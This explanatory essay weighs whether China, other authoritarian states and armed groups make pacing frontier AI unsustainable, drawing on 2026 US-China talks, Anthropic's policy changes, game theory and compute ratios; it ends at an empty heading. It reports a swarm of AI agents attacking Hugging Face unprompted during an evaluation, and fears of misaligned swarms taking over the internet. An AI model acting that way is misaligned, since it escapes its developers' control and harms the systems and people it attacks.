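# Whether authoritarian states and armed groups make restraint on frontier AI harder to sustain

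## What restraint on frontier AI means and who could undercut it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building better ones. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, do that work. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and some politicians have proposed slowing or limiting it. Some fear misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Others fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it.

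A recurring objection to these proposals is that authoritarian states and armed groups would not hold back and would gain from the restraint of those who did. In an authoritarian state, people cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and no independent courts or press can check those rulers. The authoritarian states that matter most for AI are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Armed groups, such as the Islamic State, al-Qaida and Hezbollah, are organisations outside state control that use organised violence. These actors differ greatly in their AI capabilities. China builds models close to the best, while al-Qaida has no prospect of training one, so a policy that China could wreck might survive anything al-Qaida did.

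A frontier model needs compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power used to train and run the model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so that they can add up chips of different makes. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability, and better ones get more capability from the same chips. Data are the text, code and worked examples the model learns from. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

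Advanced chips are much easier to keep within a country than methods or model weights. Few companies can make the best chips, and governments can count those chips and block their export. Methods spread through papers and staff who change jobs, and the weights of even a very large model fit on a few storage drives. Developers who are behind can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Distillation, copied methods, cheaper data and theft are together called drafting, after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind someone else. Drafting can make a country's lead (how many months its best models come before equally capable ones elsewhere) shorter than its advantage in chips would suggest.

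### Five forms of restraint

Restraint on frontier AI is any deliberate limit on building or releasing it. Pacing is a mild version that keeps development below its maximum speed without stopping it. Proposals differ in how much they would slow development, but who has to take part matters more for the objection about rivals.

One company or state can slow down immediately and without anyone's consent, but everyone else carries on. The same problem arises within a single country. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a published exchange between two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht and Singer (2026) discuss what would happen if most American developers agreed to slow down and one major developer did not. Anton Leicht answered that "we still face almost as much risk".

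Development continues when a company delays a model's release. The company finishes the model, keeps it in-house or gives a few vetted users access, and uses the delay to test the model or let defenders fix the weaknesses it can find. The delay helps only until someone else releases an equally good model.

A coalition of democracies would slow down together and try to keep everyone else behind, chiefly by withholding chips. The United States already withholds chips but is not slowing down. In mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the US government tightened scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and moved to stop Chinese companies from renting time on machines abroad that use restricted chips.

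A verified agreement would include the rivals, in practice at least China. Verification methods, such as inspecting data centres or tracking chips, give each party justified confidence that the others are keeping the agreement, so it does not have to rely on their word alone.

Limits on spreading model weights differ from all of these because a breach is permanent. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once a developer or a thief publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a state that has trained too fast can at least stop training.

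### Three kinds of outsider

China is the only authoritarian state near the frontier. It trains strong models, and its companies publish the weights of many of them. It could overtake a rival that slowed down, and it could supply models to everyone else.

Russia, Iran and North Korea mainly use models that others have built. Vladimir Putin has said that Russian developers can now compete internationally, according to *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек*, a report in the Russian weekly AiF. AiF offered no evidence for this. Restraint elsewhere gives these states no obvious path to the frontier. They gain when good models are easy to download, rent or steal.

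The relevant measure for armed groups is uplift, meaning how much better someone performs a harmful task with AI than without it. Any uplift they get comes from models developed by others, either commercial services whose safeguards they bypass or open-weight models they run privately.

| Form of restraint | China | Russia, Iran, North Korea | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company or state slows alone | Can close the lead and perhaps take it | Go on using the best model they can get | No direct effect |
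| Delayed release | Can release an equal model first | Can steal the model or use an equal one | Gain when anyone releases an equal model with open weights |
| Coalition of democracies | The rival the coalition has to stay ahead of | Can help China get round chip controls | No direct effect |
| Verified agreement including rivals | Could cheat in secret or leave openly | Could host somebody else's secret project | No direct effect |
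| Limits on spreading weights | One company can undo them by publishing | Can steal weights and pass them on | Gain most from any breach, since one copy is enough |

Under a treaty limiting training, Russia, Iran and North Korea would matter mostly as places where others could train frontier models, because a government can offer land, electricity and secrecy without knowing how to build such a model itself. Armed groups cannot break a limit on training, since they train nothing at that scale, but they are the reason many people want limits on release. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore address much of the risk from armed groups if it covered the publication of model weights, even if no armed group signed it, but would not address that risk if it covered only the speed of training.

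### Hard to agree and hard to sustain

People who say that restraint "won't work because of China" may mean that China will never agree to it, or that restraint would collapse after it had begun because China cheated, left, or had never joined and was catching up. These claims need different evidence. A foreign ministry's refusal to negotiate, for example, is evidence about the prospects of a treaty, but very little evidence about whether Beijing would keep one it had signed.

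The forms of restraint also differ in this way. A company that slows down alone doesn't need to reach an agreement, so its whole difficulty is continuing as others gain on it. A verified treaty with China would be very hard to get, but if the verification is good, it may be the most durable of the five. A coalition of democracies falls between the two, since its members trust one another more but have to stay ahead of a state that has promised them nothing.

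An agreement can fail because a party runs a covert project, meaning frontier AI development hidden from the others, or because a party openly abandons the limits. The danger of open withdrawal depends on breakout time, which is how long the state that leaves needs to overtake those still keeping the limits. The others have time to respond if breakout takes years, but a nervous government may prefer to leave first if it takes only weeks. A party with no means of checking may also quit because it wrongly suspects cheating.

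Older security agreements show that a state can sign an agreement and later stop following it. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), an American site on military affairs, gives the example of the Vienna Document, under which states in the European security system exchange information about their armed forces. Governments developed that arrangement over decades, from the Helsinki accords of 1975 to its last revision in 2011. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information.

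### From July to December 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which nearly 1,400 of them signed. As quoted by Leicht and Singer, it calls for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not call for a slowdown. Automated AI development is work in which AI systems help to build their successors. Scott Singer adds that the science of verification is still "nascent", and that nobody yet knows which tools are technically possible or most useful.

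On the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went further and called for pacing itself, because safety work needs time to catch up. Leaders of several other companies joined him. His proposal included embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with access to a company's internal models, logs and communications. According to Leicht, the industry would still have to define "paced", for example by capability or by the share of compute that goes to new models, find a way to check compliance, and win over the government. The government would then need to clear legal barriers to coordination and extend the arrangement to other countries. President Trump had indicated that he was not interested, and Leicht thought Congress unlikely to act in time. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering".

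Both governments were nonetheless preparing to talk about AI. Later that month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade-consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. This meant that the officials who negotiate tariffs were also handling AI.

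Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) had Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel through which each government could alert the other to AI incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not show that the dialogue is about superintelligence specifically. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes his campaign to put the term into all US documents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, except that Beijing's refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and places the next exchange "in November" where Washington's says "by November". Both commit the parties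 to exchanging views on risks and benefits.

According to a War on the Rocks commentary, the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development and come without enforcement or verification. The commentary classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps by which rivals become more transparent to each other, and compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to head off miscalculation, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The hotline did not reduce either side's arsenal, and the AI channel likewise does not limit training runs.

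On 10 November Bessent described a slightly more ambitious agenda, in which he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rules on remote access to chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

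The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Pacific economies, and Trump's public remarks that week were mixed. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. He also told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal guardrails would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to Reuters material carried in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that the two countries would do "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

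The most specific result came from Bessent, in a television interview the same day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first commitment covers any military decision and the second only major actions. No text settles which scope applies, since VOA found the understanding in none of the written statements released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relaying Chinese state media, gave Xi's position as being that AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans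 should always be* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a precise and verified version would govern how armies use AI, not how fast companies build it. Bessent said the understanding had no bearing on the competition between the two countries.

Russia has no part in these arrangements. Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen. *البيت الأبيض*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, lists nuclear risk, oil supply and reform of the United Nations among the subjects of the three leaders' statement, but not AI.

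Trump and Xi touched on AI when they talked in Shenzhen, but the formal exchange due by November was to come later. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks. It remains unconfirmed whether that session took place or what it produced. The trade truce around those talks runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

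## The case that rivals make slowing down self-defeating

Many opponents of restraint accept that frontier AI could be dangerous. They still reject slowing down, because they think it would leave the most powerful models in worse hands without making anyone safer. The full argument has five premises:

1. Frontier AI gives whoever leads in it a large military, economic or political advantage.
2. Some rivals will not restrain themselves, whatever they promise.
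3. Those rivals are close enough to overtake anyone who slows down.
4. Nobody could detect or punish their cheating in time.
5. A world in which they lead is worse than one in which everybody races.

If all five claims are true, a country that slows down gives up its lead and gets no safety in return, because someone else builds the dangerous systems anyway. Most people who make this argument state only one or two of the claims and assume the rest.

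### The argument in Washington

Donald Trump's version of the argument is mostly about the value of winning. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He also argued that winning would help with the risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

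Doubt about the warnings and fear of China are separate reasons not to slow down. If the warnings are false, nobody needs to slow down, whatever China does. If they are true, winning the race helps only if the winner then uses some of its lead to work on safety, which is itself a way of slowing down.

David Sacks, who designed the administration's hands-off approach to AI regulation, told the company heads to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. The companies had asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety. Sacks's position is hard to reconcile with the president's, because if an American slowdown would give China the lead, it would do so whether the companies or the government had chosen it.

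The argument had reached Congress two years earlier, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the top recommendation of 32 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission used AGI to mean systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains. Tong notes in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission named no specific investment strategy.

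The commission also wrote that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. It was describing critical technologies in general, so this is weak evidence that China was close in AI. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the whole proposal "threadbare". Trump thinks the United States is ahead, yet he reached much the same conclusion as the commission, which suggests that the size of the prize matters more to both than how close China is.

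### Anthropic's version

Anthropic made a milder form of the argument about its own conduct in February 2026. The company has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, since September 2023. Early versions committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability.

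Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that the total risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous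 AI development*.

Competition was not the only reason. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed three difficulties:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. On biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
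- Some of the safeguards it might need were beyond any single company. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

A company without competitors could have met the last difficulty by waiting, for years if necessary. Rivals are what made waiting look pointless.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives his personal view in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks a lone slowdown would probably be counterproductive and "mostly be seen as crying wolf", because the evidence of danger would not yet persuade outsiders. He also thinks the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement, because staff knew that declaring a model had crossed the threshold could force a pause that would badly damage the company for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to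 conclude that models had not crossed it.

Anthropic's old pledge always had conditions, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" heading recklessly towards catastrophe. A later version widened this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if others were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and tightens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They also see a drawback, since a pause would have been a credible warning that the company thought the risks were serious. Some commenters on the LessWrong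 copy of Karnofsky's post were harsher. One called the change the breaking of a meaningful promise, and another recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if it needs to, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and also when its competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic therefore did not conclude that it should race, and its policy makes the closeness of rivals (premise 3) a condition that it has to check each time. Those rivals include any careless developer, American or not, so a law binding every American company would remove part of the problem without China's agreement.

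### Armed groups and the need for better defences

Armed groups can't overtake the leading companies, so the argument about them is different. The claim is that dangerous tools will reach these groups whatever the companies do, so the people who protect software, power grids and public health need the best models first. Anthropic's 2023 escape clause contained a hint of this reasoning, since it applied where AI itself was "helpful in such defense".

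People who disagree about racing to build AGI agree that the technology is dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains several views on racing. The political scientist James Fearon thinks the main threat from AGI is that individuals and non-state groups could make weapons of mass destruction or subvert whole societies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects AI to make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier, but he concludes that the speed of the race is the problem.

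Whether speed helps the defenders depends on where the attackers' model comes from. Suppose defenders get a strong model in month 4 and armed groups get an equally strong one in month 12. The defenders have eight months to find and fix weaknesses. If the attackers' model is a leaked copy of the defenders' own, a six-month slowdown moves both dates, to months 10 and 18, and the defenders still have eight months. But if a rival developer will publish the attackers' model in month 12 regardless, the same slowdown leaves the defenders only two months.

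The armed-group version therefore supports speed only if some developer near the frontier will publish its weights whether or not others slow down. It thus relies on two premises from the argument about states, that a rival is unwilling to slow down (premise 2) and that the rival is close (premise 3). If theft and leaks are the likelier sources, better security and early access for defenders would do more than speed. In either case, the head start helps only if defenders use it.

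### The prisoner's dilemma

The argument about states resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory. Each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both act selfishly. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell below gives an illustrative score for the United States, then one for China.

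| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is the dominant strategy because it scores higher either way. The same is true for China, so both race and score 2, though each would score 3 if both held back.

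Only a change in the scores can change the outcome, so more trust would not help. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, restraint has an expected score of 3p. Racing has an expected score of 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Racing is ahead by 2 − p, which is still 1 when the United States is certain that China will hold back (p = 1).

An agreement changes the incentives if cheats get caught. Suppose both sides have agreed to restrain and one secretly races. With probability d, the other side notices in time and races too, so the cheat scores 2. Otherwise the cheat scores 4. Cheating therefore scores 4 − 2d on average, against 3 for keeping the agreement, so it is the better choice only when d is below one half. That exact threshold depends on the invented scores, but in general detection can deter without being certain, provided that it comes early enough for the other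 side to respond. A government that misses the cheating scores 0, however, so a cautious one would want the chance of detection to be much higher than one half. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei thinks the incentive to break a broad agreement on the pace of AI could be enormous.

Players who expect to meet again can also escape the dilemma, because each can punish cheating in the next round. Taken literally, Trump's phrase rules this out, because whoever wins AI would win for good and there would be no next round.

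Karnofsky thinks the model is too hopeful. He was writing about companies, and he believes some of them would treat a competitor's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". A player in the table would do that too, since racing while the other side pauses scores 4 and pausing as well scores 3. But he seems to have in mind a rival that prefers a general race even to mutual restraint. Suppose China scored the race at 3 and mutual restraint at 2. An agreement on restraint alone would then leave China worse off than racing, and the United States would have to offer it something else, such as chips or trade.

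### If a premise fails

If leading did not bring a large advantage (premise 1), a rival's lead would do little harm and the rest of the argument would not matter. How large the advantage must be depends on the conclusion being defended. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) find that the call for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, presupposes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. For that, the jump in capability would have to be too fast for rivals to keep up, and the new system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

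Fearon doubts that it could. Nobody could realistically test a disarming strike beforehand, and the other side could use decoys or change how it delivers its weapons. So even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. This argument doesn't address the economic and political advantages, but they support only the weaker conclusion that slowing down has serious drawbacks, which a government might accept if it thought the danger serious enough.

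If either premise 2 (rivals are unwilling to slow down) or premise 4 (cheating is undetectable) fails, the other can partly make up for it. A rival that races openly defeats a unilateral slowdown even if detection is perfect. Detection matters once the rival has signed an agreement, and its past treaty violations are then a reason not to trust it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, put AI in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear facilities are visible and have few uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel, rather than race, and make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones.

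Racing dominates in the table even if premise 2 is false, because winning scores 4 and mutual restraint only 3. But a government that says it races only because China will is implying that it would prefer mutual restraint to winning. Such a government should score winning below mutual restraint, and a credible assurance from China would be enough for it to hold back. Katzke and Futerman, who think the risk of catastrophe does make winning worse than mutual restraint, call this a trust dilemma. Trump's remarks are closer to the table, since he wants to win.

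How closely a rival follows (premise 3) determines how long the leading country can slow down without losing its lead. A country twelve months ahead can lose three months and still lead, so the premise may be false for a short slowdown and true for a long one. The premise also assumes that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows. A follower that relies on copying the leader would have less to copy and may slow down too.

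Someone can accept the other premises and still reject the conclusion by denying premise 5, that a rival's lead is worse than a general race. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage answers that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Katzke and Futerman add that the first premise undermines the last, because a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it.

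## The case for slowing only as far as the lead allows

A country that is ahead in AI can use its lead as time to work on safety. In "The Free World Must Prevail," from *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that "every month of lead will matter for safety" because two sides in a tight race would both drop their precautions. He was mainly urging the United States to win. Dario Amodei has since used the same idea to argue for slowing down. He wants American companies to use part of their lead for safety, stop slowing down before the lead runs out, and widen it in the meantime.

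### Amodei's three steps

Earlier in 2026 Amodei opposed slowing down because he thought authoritarian countries would keep going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, progress has sped up sharply since about the summer, as AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unprompted. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

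He also thinks researchers could now use the extra time well. They could learn little about the dangers from the models of 2023, which were too weak, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan starts with embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has agreed to admit whatever its competitors do. They come first because other companies need a way to check a promise to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expects the evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

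Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require an exemption from antitrust law. The last step is to try to bring in authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei thinks a global pause is "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

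Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei on the limit to the middle step: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If they slow by more than that, Amodei writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists his proposals for achieving this, including refusing to sell China advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. An agreement that included China would remove the limit, since the lead would not shrink if both countries slowed.

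On 30 November, Amodei (2026) restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed laws to carry it out. One would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI* that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic will start with 14. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay a lot of time in a race where the American companies are usually a few months apart at most and China is rarely more than six months to a year behind them.

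The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly small. If six more generations of Claude models separate the take-off of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks. The number is small partly because a company acting alone can slow down only by as much as its lead over other American companies, which is shorter than the country's lead over China.

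In September Amodei considered laws that would slow companies down by either capping the compute they use to improve their models or blocking any model that became too capable for its safeguards. He now prefers blocking, according to Parekh, because it rewards companies for making models safer. But blocking could slow companies for longer than the lead allows. A regulator can choose a cap to suit a seven-month lead, whereas a blocked model has to wait until its safeguards are ready, even if that takes two years.

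### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before Amodei's essay, described what a long lead might look like. In its first scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the adoption of AI in democracies. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second scenario, the United States does not act. Chinese models are a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and cheap Chinese models run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres around the world.

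Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race, American and Chinese companies would be pushed to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A company worried about safety therefore wants a long lead. But in the first scenario American companies never slow down. They have "breathing room", and Anthropic doesn't say how much of it they would use. It also doesn't consider that the United States might tighten its controls and China might stay close anyway. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since Chinese companies sell cheaper competitors to its models.

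### What a seven-month lead can buy

Most estimates put the American lead at about seven months. Suppose China keeps its present speed whatever the United States does. If American companies work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so China draws level after 14 months. At three-quarter speed, China draws level after 28 months. The time it takes is the lead divided by the fraction by which American companies slow down.

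| American speed | Months to parity, 7-month lead | Months to parity, 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7 | 14 |
| Half speed | 14 | 28 |
| Three-quarter speed | 28 | 56 |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not add to the total delay. American companies that work at half speed for 14 months make seven months' worth of progress, which leaves them seven months behind where they would have been. At three-quarter speed for 28 months, they make 21 months' worth and are again seven months behind. The longest they can delay a dangerous capability without letting China reach it first is the length of their lead.

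Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, so a seven-month lead is too short for him unless China also slows down. The 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's first scenario would be enough, but only if American companies used nearly all of it. David Sacks would not use any of the lead to slow down. He said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", and so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The length of the lead doesn't determine which of them is right, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

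### If China depends on American progress

China would probably not keep its current speed if the United States slowed down. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, concludes that the American lead would probably survive such a slowdown. Chinese companies progress faster by following American ones, and the article estimates that without this advantage China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

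The last column of the table shows the result if drafting gained China nothing more. China would keep its current models, including whatever its companies have already copied, but to get beyond them without help it would need resources it is not due to have for about seven more months. If American companies moved at half speed, they would then stay ahead for about 28 months. The true figure is probably between 14 and 28 months, because spies and published papers would still help China, but less and less as it got closer and had less to copy.

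ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One restricts what companies put into their research, for example by capping compute or limiting the use of AI to automate that research. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so companies that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than one might expect.

The article's figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute American companies could give up before losing their lead. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. On past trends, this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, the ratio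 would fall to 8 and they would still be about three months ahead after distillation. If they gave up three-quarters, the lead would be gone. They would lose less of their lead if China's gain from distillation shrank with the gap, as it might.

The other kind is delayed release, which leaves development running at full speed. If drafting saves China six months and American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or even widen. But anyone who looked only at released models might think China was catching up, which could make the policy hard to defend in Congress.

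Delayed release does much less to reduce the dangers that worry Amodei. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Delaying release therefore puts the lead at less risk but offers weaker protection against loss of control.

### Forethought's case for a lead in chips

Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, thinks the real American advantage is a large stock of compute, which would remain even if Chinese models caught up. He therefore thinks the lead should not be measured in months. The pacing he has in mind would slow only research, and people would go on using AI as much as before.

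Parrack first questions whether pacing would delay development. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But the evidence comes mainly from one company in one bad year. If pacing really caused no delay, companies would also have their own reason to do it and would hardly need a law. His stronger argument is that a lead is worth little if China can steal the model weights, and that companies could use the extra time to protect them.

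His main argument starts from a national advantage of about 9 to 1 in compute, and he puts the ratio between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore estimates that the American company would work about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, if both had equally good models. It could then match its rival's speed with less than 30 per cent of its compute. If it used 57 per cent, twice as much as the rival, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety and security.

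The remaining chips can run AI systems for companies and the armed forces. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China and put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research, he adds, one American company could match that effort and the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. If three American companies each matched it, the ratio would be about 15.

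The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1 and Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 measure different things. Parrack's figure covers all the AI compute in each country, including chips that cloud companies and ordinary businesses use. The institute compares the top American AI companies with the Chinese ones and counts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. National estimates also vary. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of compute capacity and China 12, a ratio of about 6 to 1, while *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) put the ratio at about 10 to 1.

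| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All compute in each country, 2025 (RAND) | about 6 to 1 |
| All compute in each country, 2026 (Parrack) | about 9 to 1 |
| One leading American company and its Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | about 3.5 to 1 |
| Top American companies and Chinese companies (Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk) | about 16 to 1 |

The compute ratios of 16 and 3.5 are harder to reconcile. If each leading American company had 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, the United States would need four or five such companies for every Chinese one to reach 16 to 1 overall. The argument about drafting depends on which ratio is used. By the scaling that gives a lead of 13 months for a ratio of 16, a ratio of 3.5 would give only about six months, roughly the actual lead. Drafting would then explain little of how close China is, and China would lose little if American companies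 slowed down.

### Three ways to lose the advantage

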